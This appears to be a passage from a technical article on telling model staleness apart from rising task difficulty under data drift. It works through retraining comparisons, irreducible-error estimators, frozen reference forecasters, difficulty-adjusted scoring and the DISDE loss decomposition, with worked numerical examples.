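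The paper's appendix has better evidence. Yao and colleagues trained models there on data from all periods and scored them on the later data. The next table combines the two sets of results. Scores are accuracy, except for hospital deaths, where they are AUC × 100.

| Task | Earlier score | Later score | Reference score | Raw drop | Controlled gap | Difficulty change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
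| Yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 | 18.5 | 15.1 | 3.4 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Hospital deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 | 18.0 | 18.1 | −0.1 |
| Hospital readmissions | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 | 11.7 | −4.1 | 15.8 |
| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Research paper titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

On five of the six tasks, the reference model recovered most or all of the drop, which supports the paper's claim. On the sixth, predicting whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 15 days, it did worse than the original model. Yao and colleagues cite large gaps on all the tasks as evidence that the drops did not come from the tasks getting harder, but the readmission gap is in the opposite direction. The original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three training runs, so the reversal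 may be chance. Even so, the readmission results give no reason to expect that retraining would have helped on that task.

The positive gaps may be too large. Combining the periods probably gave the reference models more training data, whereas WILDS matched the size of the training sets. The paper also describes the later test set as containing every later example, so the reference models may have been trained on some of the test examples.

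The raw drops also overstate typical ageing because Yao and colleagues tried several dates for dividing each dataset and chose the one with the largest difference between earlier and later accuracy. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs visible shifts, but an analyst who picks a date from a chart because the score seems worst after it will exaggerate the decline in the same way.

Scores can also improve while a model becomes outdated. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) describe this for a model that predicts loan defaults in *TabReD*, a collection of eight industrial datasets. They trained several neural networks on the same data and used how much the networks' predictions disagreed as a rough measure of shift. On the loan data, shift and the error rate did not rise together. The paper's explanation is that irreducible noise can fall over time and hide the harm from shift.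 They say a model trained on the later period would have done better still.

The reasoning is sound, and the colonoscopy and Amazon results show that such cases exist. But a chart of errors and disagreement can't confirm that the loan data is one of them. Confirming that would require a reference model trained on the later loans. A fall in the default rate could also have lowered the error rate.

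### A fraud detector that retraining did not rescue

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, October 2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which new models declined along with the old one. Ozechi trained an Isolation Forest, which flags unusual cases without using labels, on the first 60% of a set of card transactions. He divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions and trained another forest on each.

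Between the first and last windows, the original forest's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and its area under the precision-recall curve fell by 46%. The retrained forests declined about as much. Even the forest trained on the last window did far worse on that window than on the first. Ozechi attributes the decline to the changed inputs, but if that were the cause, the forests trained on those inputs should have avoided most of the decline.

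In the last window, the best retrained forest had an F1 of 0.22, so about 0.02 of the 0.07 drop is the controlled gap and about 0.05 is the change in difficulty. The best retrained forest was already about 0.03 ahead of the original forest in the first window, so there is little sign that the original was falling further behind.

The fraud rate was 4.32% in the first window and 3.75% in the last, which lowers both metrics even if the detector's error rates stay the same. At any threshold, the number of false alarms per detected fraud rises by a factor of

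(0.9625/0.0375)/(0.9568/0.0432) = 1.16

The change in base rate can therefore lower precision and the area under the precision-recall curve by at most 14%. The actual fall was 46%. F1 would fall most if the forest detected every fraud, but even then only from 0.27 to 0.24. If precision and the true positive rate were both 0.27, F1 would fall to about 0.255. The change in base rate explains less than half of the drop in F1, and probably about a fifth.

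The timing also counts against the base rate as the main cause. Between the third and fourth windows the fraud rate rose from 3.13% to 3.75%, which should have improved both metrics, but both fell again.

The rest of the decline may come from the type of model. If frauds start to look more like ordinary purchases, an anomaly detector will miss more of them, however recently it was trained. A supervised model, which learns from labels, might still find them. Ozechi trained one, a random forest, and its AUC did not drop significantly in any window. This is weak evidence, because AUC is less sensitive than the precision-recall curve to false alarms when fraud is rare, but it is a reason to test a supervised model before concluding that fraud has become unpredictable.

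Ozechi also concluded that the relation between inputs and fraud had not changed, partly because giving a classifier the fraud label didn't help it predict which period a transaction came from. That test has little power because only about 4% of transactions were fraudulent, so even a complete change in what fraud looked like would barely affect the classifier's accuracy.

### Deciding whether to retrain

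The decision to retrain depends on the gap between the current model and a new one after deployment. The reference models in the insurance study, like those in WILDS, were trained on data from the period they were scored on, so their scores don't measure this gap directly. To estimate it, the analyst should train a candidate model on the data available at some past date and score it on the period that followed.

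The tweet table already makes this comparison each year. At the end of 2018, someone still using the 2014 model would have had scores only up to the 2018 row, where the newest model scored 0.8 points higher. Training on the 2018 tweets would have gained 2.2 points in 2019. One year's gap only roughly predicts the next year's, which is a reason to keep several years of results.

*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) presents software that simulates retraining decisions. At each past date, it trains a model on the data available then and scores it on all later periods. It also compares training on the four most recent periods with training on the whole history, and with training on a random sample of the history the same size as the recent set. If the sample does as well as the recent data, recency adds little, and the full history will probably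 do better because it is larger. Across six sources of medical data, using the full history was often best, but recent data alone did better in some cases. Such testing is uncommon. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health accounted for time in its evaluation.

The analyst then compares the gap with the cost of retraining. Suppose a lender handles 50,000 applications a month, each wrong prediction costs $10, and training, checking and installing a new model costs $9,000. A gap of 2 points means 1,000 avoidable errors a month, or $10,000, so retraining pays for itself in less than a month. If the gap is only 0.5 points, the lower end of the interval from the paired test, retraining saves $2,500 a month and takes almost four months to pay for itself. If some errors cost more than others, the analyst should weight the disagreements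 by cost, because a model with more correct predictions can still lose more money.

How often to retrain depends on how fast the gap grows. Let C be the cost of retraining and g the amount by which the monthly cost of avoidable errors rises each month. If the lender retrains every T months and each new model starts with no gap, the average monthly cost is

C/T + gT/2

which is lowest at

T = √(2C/g)

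If the lender's gap grows by 0.1 points a month, g is 50 errors at $10 each, or $500. The best interval is √(18,000/500), or six months, and the average cost is $3,000 a month. Retraining every three months or every twelve would cost $3,750 a month. An interval that is wrong by a factor of two adds only 25% to the cost, so a rough estimate of g is good enough.

Late labels add a cost that more frequent retraining can't remove. If outcomes take four months to arrive, each new model starts four months out of date, which costs the lender an extra 4 × $500 = $2,000 a month. Under the same assumptions, the best retraining interval is still six months.

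A fixed retraining schedule makes less sense when the gap appears suddenly and then stays the same, as it seemed to for the Amazon reviews in WILDS. If the lender's gap follows this pattern, the lender should retrain once and wait for evidence of another change.

Teams should also compare retraining with other ways to spend the same money. Ji and colleagues examined a model that predicts headache diagnoses from the previous 30 days of claims. The 2019 model's AUC fell from 0.638 in 2019 to 0.616 in 2020, while a 2020 model reached 0.634, so retraining would have recovered about four fifths of the drop. But a 2019 model that used the previous 365 days of claims had an AUC of 0.678 in 2020, a gain more than three times as large as the gain from retraining.

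Switching to a better type of model can also help more than retraining on newer data. On the 2019 tweets, retraining the GloVe model on newer tweets raised F1 from 54.1 to 63.0, while switching to RoBERTa and keeping the 2014 training tweets raised it to 77.8. Some of RoBERTa's advantage may come from its more recent general text, which included material from up to early 2019. The analyst should compare types of model on later test data, because Rubachev and colleagues found that the ranking can differ from the one on randomly chosen test cases. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on later data.

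If new labels are the main expense, the old model can sometimes supply them. Agarwal and Nenkova tested self-labelling, in which the old model labels new data for training the new one. It consistently improved results, and on the tweets it worked better than new human labels. The new model can also learn the old model's mistakes, so the lender would still need some independently labelled cases from the later period to measure the gap.

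## Measuring how predictable the outcome is in each period

When a reference model does no better than the deployed one, the later cases may be unpredictable for any model, or the reference model may be too weak. To tell which, the analyst needs an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on retraining. It can come from the spread of the outcomes, a forecaster that never changes, or the score the deployed model would get if its forecasts were correct.

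### Averaging the smaller probability

If p is the true probability of a positive outcome for a case, the best possible classifier predicts the likelier class and is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The average of this over all cases is the lowest achievable error rate, which is the irreducible error when the loss counts mistakes instead of averaging squared differences. In the two-group example, it rises from 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32.

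*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposed estimating the irreducible error this way. The method requires neither a model nor the inputs. With exact probabilities for 1,000 cases, by the paper's bound, the estimate is within 2.1 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time.

In practice p is unknown. One substitute is the share of several annotators who answer "positive" for each case, but with few annotators, using it underestimates the smaller of p and 1 − p on average. If p is 0.5, three annotators all agree a quarter of the time, and the case counts as 0. Otherwise they split two to one, and it counts as 1/3. The average is 0.25, half the true value of 0.5. In the two-group example, three annotators per case would give 0.122 and 0.196 instead of 0.18 and 0.32, so the estimated rise would be about half the real one.

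But 0.122 and 0.196 are exactly the irreducible squared losses from the first section. Three annotators split with probability 3p(1 − p), and each split counts as 1/3, so the average is the variance, p(1 − p). For squared loss, two independent annotators are enough. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half their disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of the irreducible error.

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that, for error rates, having few labels can only bias the estimate downward. The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of labels per case when p is far from one half, and more slowly when p is close to it. With 50 labels per case and p at 0.1, it is at most 0.002. In the paper's main example, which has 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the limit on the bias falls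 from 0.557 to 0.00276. But the example assumes an irreducible error of at most 0.0005. Because the estimate can't be negative, that assumption alone limits the downward bias to 0.0005, which is tighter than the paper's limit.

### When annotators see different inputs

The images in that illustration come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, misclassified only 0.05% of them when sorting animals from other objects. Ishida and colleagues estimated the irreducible error from about 50 new labels per image. The network's error was below this estimate, which should be impossible. They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, but its error was still below the estimate on a fresh set of images.

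Ishida and colleagues attribute this to the two sets of labels coming from different inputs. The original labels came from image searches made before the photographs were shrunk, while the new annotators saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. When they scored the network against the new annotators' answers, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it. If any model's error is below the estimated irreducible error by more than sampling error can explain, the estimate and the score were probably computed from different kinds of labels.

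On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the estimated irreducible error was 3.48% and a standard network's error was 3.85%, so a better model could have removed only about 0.4 percentage points of error.

For the two periods to be comparable, the annotators should see what the model sees, in the same form both times. The method works only for labels that people assign by judgement. A loan, for example, has one outcome, so asking ten people whether the borrower will default measures how much their opinions vary rather than how predictable default is.

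### Using a model's own forecasts

For loans, the analyst could use a model's forecasts in place of p. Raw forecasts are risky because neural networks are often overconfident. Ishida and colleagues found that this overconfidence tended to make the estimate too low in three of four artificial datasets.

Ushio and colleagues therefore recalibrate the forecasts first. Their preferred method, isotonic calibration, sorts the cases by forecast and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the recorded outcomes. They prove that the estimate converges to the true irreducible error if the original forecasts rank the cases correctly. Calibration alone isn't enough. If half of all cases are positive, a forecast of 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated but gives an estimated error rate of 50%, even if the inputs separate the classes completely.

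A stale model can cause the same mistake. Suppose group B contains two equal halves that the model's inputs can distinguish. Both halves had an outcome probability of 0.5 in the earlier period, but the probabilities are now 0.1 and 0.9. The deployed model still forecasts 0.5 for both, and recalibration doesn't change that. The estimated variance in B is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.09. Retraining could remove the difference, but the method counts it as irreducible error. With plenty of data, recalibrating the deployed model's forecasts therefore gives an upper limit on the irreducible error. That limit could rise because outcomes have become less predictable or because the model ranks cases less well than it did.

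Ishida and colleagues used a similar calculation to follow one task over time. They calibrated the average reviewer scores for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, against the decisions to accept or reject them.

| Year | Estimated irreducible error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.8% | ±1.0 |
| 2018 | 8.7% | ±0.9 |
| 2019 | 7.9% | ±0.7 |
| 2020 | 8.8% | ±0.5 |
| 2021 | 9.3% | ±0.5 |
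| 2022 | 9.6% | ±0.5 |
| 2023 | 8.0% | ±0.4 |

They describe the series as fairly stable, but the fall of 1.6 points from 2022 to 2023 is well outside its margin of error of about 0.6. A model that predicted decisions from these scores could have improved by that much without being changed. The estimate covers only how predictable the decision is from the average score, and it leaves out withdrawn papers. If more authors with poor scores withdrew in some years, the remaining decisions in those years would have been closer calls.

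To test such estimators on real data, Ushio and colleagues used a method called FeeBee, which adds a known amount of label noise and checks whether the estimate rises as it should. If a share ρ of the labels is replaced by coin flips, an irreducible error of β becomes

ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)β

The true β is unknown, but it lies between zero and the error of the best known model. The method penalises estimates outside this range. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, isotonic calibration missed the range by about 0.003 on average. Beta calibration, which fits a three-parameter curve, missed it by 0.024 and 0.088. The test is much weaker on the ICLR data because no good model was available. The upper limit was instead the error rate from rejecting every paper, which made the range wide.

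The same formula shows why these estimates can't separate label noise from real unpredictability. The clerks in the first section's example had the same effect as replacing a quarter of the labels with coin flips, so the estimate would rise just as if the outcomes had become less predictable. Distinguishing the two requires a relabelling audit or a check against the original source.

### Comparing similar cases

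An analyst who has the inputs can compare each case's outcome with that of its nearest neighbour, the most similar other case. If the two cases have the same outcome probability p, their outcomes differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Half the disagreement rate then estimates the irreducible squared loss, as it does with two annotators.

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that this disagreement rate, R, also limits the lowest achievable error rate, β. With unlimited data,

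(1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 ≤ β ≤ R

In the two-group example, R is 0.244 in the earlier period and 0.392 in the later one. The irreducible error is therefore between 0.142 and 0.244 in the earlier period and between 0.268 and 0.392 in the later one. These ranges don't overlap, so the analyst could conclude, without knowing any of the true probabilities, that the irreducible error had risen.

In practice, neighbours may not be very similar, especially when there are many inputs, and this weakens the method. If the later period has fewer cases, its neighbours are further apart, and R can rise even though the outcomes are as predictable as before. The analyst should therefore use samples of equal size, and should also avoid pairing two records from the same customer. As a check, the analyst can repeat the calculation on half of each sample. If R rises noticeably, the neighbours are too far apart for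 the limits to be reliable.

### Forecasters that never change

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) regularly upgrades its forecasting system, so its scores may improve because the system is better or because the weather is more predictable. To separate the two, ECMWF also scores forecasts made with a frozen version of the system, currently the one used for ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

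The skill of ECMWF's rain forecasts began to fall in 2022. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found a similar fall in the frozen system's score and attributed the decline to natural variation in the weather. Skill has since recovered, and the live system's lead over the frozen one is close to its highest level. The average error in predicting a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead also reached a record low of just under 150 km, but it had been roughly constant relative to the frozen system for several years, so Haiden and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a more predictable season.

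They also use a much simpler reference, a "persistence" forecast that the weather will stay as it is. Errors in six-day forecasts reached new lows in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, persistence errors had also fallen slightly, so more predictable weather probably contributed to the improvement. In the northern hemisphere, persistence errors had risen, which makes the improvement there more convincing. A lender could use a simple rule based on past arrears in the same way.

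A frozen system's score would also fall if rain gauges became less accurate, so this method can't separate unpredictability from label noise either. A second set of measurements helps tell them apart. ECMWF, for example, compares some forecasts with both weather-balloon readings and its own estimate of the state of the atmosphere. If a frozen system's score falls against only one of these, the measurements are a likely cause.

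The fixed forecaster must also do poorly on the same cases as the system being monitored. Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach, in *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring*, checked this by correlating the two systems' daily scores, after subtracting the live system's average score under each version so that upgrades wouldn't affect the result. For five-day temperature forecasts, the ERA5 system's scores accounted for 88% of the daily variation in the live system's scores, compared with 80% for its predecessor, ERA-Interim. ERA-Interim used an 80 km grid, while the live system had moved to 9 km, and ERA-Interim couldn't make use of some changes in the available observations. A lender can compare the weekly losses of its fixed and live models in the same way. If the correlation weakens, the fixed model is becoming a poorer measure of how hard the cases are.

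ECMWF also reruns its forecasting system on past dates, partly to see how skill varies from year to year. If a lender scored its model on ten archived years and found that accuracy often moved by 4 points, another 4-point fall would be less alarming.

Fixed forecasters work well for weather because the laws of physics don't change. They can mislead when they rely on relations learned from customers' behaviour, which change over time. Suppose the outcome probability is 0.2 for half of all cases and 0.8 for the other half, and then the two halves swap probabilities. The deployed model's squared loss rises from 0.16 to 0.16 + 0.6² = 0.52. A fixed forecaster that learned the same relation gets worse by the same amount, so the analyst would conclude that outcomes had become less predictable, even though the irreducible error is still 0.16.

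In this case a constant forecast of 50% would reveal the mistake. Its loss is 0.25 in both periods, so the deployed model must have at least 0.27 of excess error. Most models go stale more gradually and still beat a constant forecast, so using several fixed forecasters that rely on different relations, such as an expert's rule and a model from another supplier, is safer. If their losses rise by different amounts, at least one of them is probably going stale.

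In weather forecasting, Haiden and colleagues report that the lead of machine-learning systems over the physics-based system tends to shrink unless the machine-learning systems are retrained on recent data. This may be partly because the physics-based system keeps improving. Comparing both with the ERA5 system would show how much each contributes to the smaller lead.

### Adjusting scores for difficulty

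Forecasting tournaments have to compare people and AI systems that answered different questions, often months apart. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this by estimating the difficulty of each question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that it uses two methods. For questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, difficulty is the squared error of the market's forecast. For questions generated from datasets, it comes from a two-way fixed effects model:

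loss of forecaster f on question q = a(f) + γ(q) + random error

Here a(f) is the forecaster's general level of loss and γ(q) is the question's difficulty. The adjusted loss, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets it out, is

loss − γ(q) + average γ

A small invented example has two forecasters and three questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average |
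|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X | 0.04 | 0.10 | – | 0.07 |
| Forecaster Y | – | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

On question 2, the only one both forecasters answered, Y's loss is 0.04 higher than X's. Setting a(X) to zero therefore makes a(Y) 0.04, and the difficulties are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26, which average 0.133. The adjusted losses are 0.133 for X and 0.173 for Y. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04 because most of the original gap came from question 3, but this result depends entirely on question 2.

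ForecastBench has the same problem on a larger scale. In 2025 its best AI model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted loss of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was extrapolated through other models, and Good Judgment raises the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that adjusted scores still ranked forecasters much better than raw scores did in the institute's simulations, with a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking instead of 0.64.

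To use this method for monitoring, an analyst replaces questions with months and scores several fixed models every month, so that γ measures how hard each month was for all of them. For the tweets in the previous section, the old models' shared jump in 2019 would appear as a fall in difficulty. If only the deployed model goes stale, its losses will rise above the fitted values month after month. If all the models go stale together, the decline will appear as rising difficulty.

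Dominus found a case where a published score fell although the forecasts behind it had not changed. The superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024. On market questions, their loss was 0.0173 lower than the market's, and that margin stayed the same. ForecastBench converts the adjusted loss into an index equal to 100 × (1 − √adjusted loss), where higher is better. Between April and August 2026, the average difficulty of its market questions rose from about 0.056 to 0.077, so the index went from

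100 × (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) = 80.3

to

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

The adjusted loss includes the average γ, so adding harder questions lowers every forecaster's index. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the average γ fixed or by reporting the difference from the reference forecaster, which stayed at −0.0173 here.

The adjustment also assumes that a harder question raises every forecaster's loss by the same amount. In Dominus's data, when the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.067 higher. Subtracting the full 0.10 would make a typical forecaster seem to improve whenever questions got harder. Part of the gap may reflect caution, since a forecaster who stays closer to 50% than the market loses less when the market is badly wrong. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a more flexible method borrowed from the analysis of exams. It estimates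 forecasters' expertise together with each event's difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply the event separates strong forecasters from weak ones.

Traders keep updating a market price, so it is less likely than a fixed reference to become outdated. But if traders get better at forecasting, an unchanged model will seem to get worse when compared with the price. The time between forecast and outcome also has to stay the same across periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) points out that an event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before it happens. A lender that starts scoring defaults within three months instead of twelve has changed the task as well as the period.

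Label noise also raises γ, because a wrongly recorded outcome looks like a hard case. The γ values of individual cases can still help to find labeling errors. Cases where several good but differently built forecasters were all confidently wrong are worth checking first.

### The score a correct model would get

Medical researchers often test a risk model on patients from a new hospital or country, where its AUC may fall because the model is wrong there or because the patients are more alike and harder to rank. Yvonne Vergouwe and colleagues proposed benchmark values in 2010 to separate these explanations. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes two of them. The model-based c-statistic is the AUC that the model would have in the new population if its forecasts were correct. The refitted c-statistic is the AUC after refitting the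 model to the new patients. (For yes-or-no outcomes, the c-statistic and AUC are the same.)

The first benchmark needs only the forecasts. Take two cases with forecasts q₁ and q₂, where q₁ is higher. If the forecasts are correct, the chance that the first case is positive and the second negative, so that the model ranks them correctly, is q₁(1 − q₂). The chance of the reverse is q₂(1 − q₁). Adding these up over all pairs gives

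model-based AUC = Σ q₁(1 − q₂) / Σ [q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)]

with half credit for pairs that have equal forecasts.

In the two-group example, the model forecasts 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, and the later shares are 60% and 40%. If the forecasts were correct, positives would make up 0.06 of all cases in A and 0.20 in B, and negatives 0.54 and 0.20. The model-based AUC would be

[0.20 × 0.54 + ½(0.06 × 0.54 + 0.20 × 0.20)] / (0.26 × 0.74) = 0.75

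The actual later AUC is 0.67. The shortfall of 0.08 shows that outcomes no longer match the forecasts, but it doesn't show that a better model exists. Refitting doesn't change the ranking, so the refitted AUC is also 0.67.

Comparing the spread of the model's risk scores in each period is a quick way to see the change in mix. Here the standard deviation of the scores, measured as the logarithm of the forecast odds, rises from 0.88 to 1.08, which means the cases are more varied and therefore easier to rank.

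Comparing a model with a refitted benchmark, a reference model retrained on local data, can lead to very different conclusions in different populations. In *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, one model had an AUC of 0.663 in the population it came from. In a second population, both it and a locally fitted model scored 0.804, so that population was easier to rank and the original model was as good there as the local one. In a third, the original model scored 0.531 and a locally fitted model scored 0.632, so most of the drop from 0.663 came from the model.

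The same idea works for squared loss, where the expected loss is the average of q(1 − q) if the forecasts are correct. For the later cases in the two-group example, this average is 0.154, the same figure as in the first section, where only the mix of cases changed. The analyst can calculate it before any later labels arrive and so get early warning that the new cases will be harder to predict.

Both calculations assume that the model's forecasts were well calibrated to begin with. If the model is overconfident, the calculated AUC will be higher and the calculated loss lower than the model can achieve. To check for this, the analyst should calculate the benchmark on earlier cases that the model wasn't trained on and compare it with the actual score. If the two don't match, the forecasts need recalibrating before the benchmark can be used for the later period.

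Specq, Ardilouze and Batté (2026), in *Perfect model estimates of seasonal forecast skill*, use a similar approach for seasonal weather. A seasonal forecast consists of many simulations of the coming months. The researchers treat each simulation in turn as the real outcome, score the average forecast against it, and use the average score to predict how accurate the forecast will be. As with the medical benchmark, if the forecast's estimate of its own uncertainty is wrong, the estimate of how predictable the season is will also be wrong.

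Later label errors affect the actual score but can't affect a benchmark calculated only from forecasts. The clerks' errors would produce the same shortfall of 0.08, so an analyst who finds a shortfall still needs to check the labels before attributing it to the model.

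## Dividing the loss between changed inputs and changed outcomes

The remedy for a rise in loss depends on whether the inputs or the outcomes have changed. If only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the old training data to match it may be enough. If outcomes have changed, the organisation may need new labels or new inputs. Cai and colleagues developed a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) that estimates how much of the rise is due to each cause. It needs labelled cases from both periods, but it can work even when the later period has too few labels to train a new model.

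### How DISDE works

To measure the effect of changed outcomes, an analyst can compare the deployed model's loss on the same inputs in both periods. This works only for inputs that occur in both. A lender that had no student applicants last year has no earlier loss for students. DISDE therefore compares the periods on a shared distribution, which favours inputs that are common in both. If an input has share p in the earlier period and q in the later one, its share of the shared distribution is proportional to

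pq/(p + q)

The method has four steps:

1. Pool equal numbers of cases from the two periods and train a classifier to predict, from the inputs alone, which period each case came from. Its output π estimates q/(p + q), the probability that a case with those inputs comes from the later period.
2. Weight each earlier case by π and each later case by 1 − π. Cases that clearly belong to their own period get little weight, and both weighted samples now follow the shared distribution.
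3. Calculate the deployed model's average loss on the earlier cases, the weighted earlier cases, the weighted later cases and the later cases.
4. Subtract each average from the next.

Write L₁ for the loss with earlier outcomes and L₂ for the loss with later outcomes, and put the mix of inputs in brackets, with s for the shared distribution. Then

L₂(q) − L₁(p) = [L₁(s) − L₁(p)] + [L₂(s) − L₁(s)] + [L₂(q) − L₂(s)]

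Only the inputs change in the first and last terms, and only the outcomes change in the middle one. The first term is large when inputs that were already hard for the model become more common. The last term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

If the samples differ in size, with a share α of the pooled cases coming from the later period, the weights become

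π/[(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] for earlier cases

(1 − π)/[(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] for later cases

In the two-group example from the first section, group A shrinks from 80% to 60% of cases and its outcome probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2. A perfect period classifier gives the probability that a case comes from the later period as 0.6/1.4 = 0.43 for A and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for B. Both weighted samples are then 72% A and 28% B.

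| Cases | Average loss | Rise from the row above | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.1220 | – | – |
| Earlier, weighted | 0.1348 | 0.0128 | Changed inputs |
| Later, weighted | 0.1924 | 0.0576 | Changed outcomes |
| Later | 0.2020 | 0.0096 | Changed inputs |

Another possible shared distribution uses the smaller of p and q for each input. This gives 75% A and 25% B, and the terms become 0.008, 0.060 and 0.012. Cai and colleagues found in their experiments that this version gave similar results to the standard one. They also tried a third version, which drops every input whose overlap is below a cut-off. Its results depended heavily on the cut-off, and they advise against it.

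DISDE works only with losses averaged over individual cases, such as squared loss or the error rate, so it can't divide a drop in F1 or AUC.

### Two-term splits depend on the order

Simpler methods have only two terms because they change all the inputs at once. As the first section showed, their results depend on whether the inputs or the outcomes change first. In the two-group example, if the inputs change first, they account for 0.032 of the rise and the outcomes for 0.048. If the outcomes change first, the inputs account for 0.016 and the outcomes for 0.064.

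The results differ by 0.016 because the two changes interact. The loss per A case rose by 0.08 while A's share fell by 0.2, and 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016. The rise applies to 80% of cases if outcomes change first and to 60% if they change last. Neither order is wrong, so two analysts who disagree about the same drop should first check whether they used the same order. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.024 to the changed inputs and 0.056 to the changed outcomes. Shapley values likewise average the effect of each change over every possible order.

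DISDE's figures, 0.0224 and 0.0576, also depend on a convention, the choice of shared distribution, but its weights are more stable. The inputs-first split weights each earlier case by q/p. If a kind of case rises from 0.1% to 5% of the data, each earlier example of it counts 50 times as much as a case equally common in both periods, so a few such examples could determine the result. Under DISDE, each counts only about twice as much (0.98 against 0.5).

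### Why changed outcomes may not justify retraining

The middle term combines the two effects that matter most for retraining. In the two-group example, the loss per A case rose by 0.07 because outcomes vary more and by 0.01 because the model's forecast is now wrong. Since A makes up 72% of the shared distribution, noise contributes 0.0504 to the middle term and wrong predictions contribute 0.0072, for a total of 0.0576. No model with the same inputs could remove the noise portion, which is seven eighths of the term.

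Cai and colleagues suggest responding to a large middle term by collecting new labels or changing the inputs, but the term alone doesn't show whether either would help. An estimator of conditional shift in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* has a similar weakness. It is accurate when each input has only one possible label, but otherwise irreducible error affects it.

A reference model can separate the two parts. The analyst trains it on later cases with the DISDE weights, then scores it and the deployed model on other later cases with the same weights. In the example, a perfect reference model has a weighted loss of 0.1852, so

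0.0576 = (0.1924 − 0.1852) + (0.1852 − 0.1348) = 0.0072 + 0.0504

The first bracket is a controlled gap on the shared distribution, and the second is a difficulty change. A weak reference model is a problem here too, because it makes wrong predictions look like noise. The decision to retrain should still be based on the unweighted gap, which is 0.006 here because A makes up only 60% of the real later cases.

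Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, fitted one model to each side's weighted data, then trained a small decision tree to describe where the two models' predictions differed most. In the two-group example, the predictions would differ by 0.1 in group A and not at all in group B. Because the method compares predictions rather than losses, extra noise alone doesn't create a difference, apart from fitting error.

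They also report relative regret, the percentage by which the old model's loss exceeds that of the best model for the new data. In the two-group example it is 0.202/0.196 − 1, or 3%, although the old model's loss rose by two thirds.

The middle term can also be zero when outcome probabilities have changed. If only B's probability changes, from 0.5 to 0.3, the deployed model's loss stays the same, as explained in the first section, and all three DISDE terms are zero. A reference model would still reduce the loss by 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008.

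### Predicting employment

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on 2018 US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a job. In the first test, they trained a model on people in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. They deliberately left education out of the inputs. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

In the other two tests, the training data had too many people aged 25 or under, whose employment is easier to predict because most are still studying. One training set contained nobody over 25, and the other contained people of all ages but too few over 25. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The standard errors, from repeating the analysis on resampled data, are all below 1 point.

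| Test | First term (inputs) | Middle term (outcomes) | Last term (inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

DISDE identified the right kind of change each time. In the first test, a new model trained only on West Virginians, with education included, was 70% accurate in Maryland. Cai and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on Maryland data that left out education, so the test doesn't show how much of the 6.29 points ordinary retraining could have recovered.

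In the second test, the period classifier relied most on age, which indicated that an age group was missing from the training data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third test, reweighting the existing training data alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

Cai and colleagues took the larger first term in the third test as a sign that reweighting might work. But the last term was still more than twice as large as the first, and their guidelines suggest collecting new data when the last term is large. They also say the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. An analyst can try reweighting first, since it requires no new labels.

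### Satellite images

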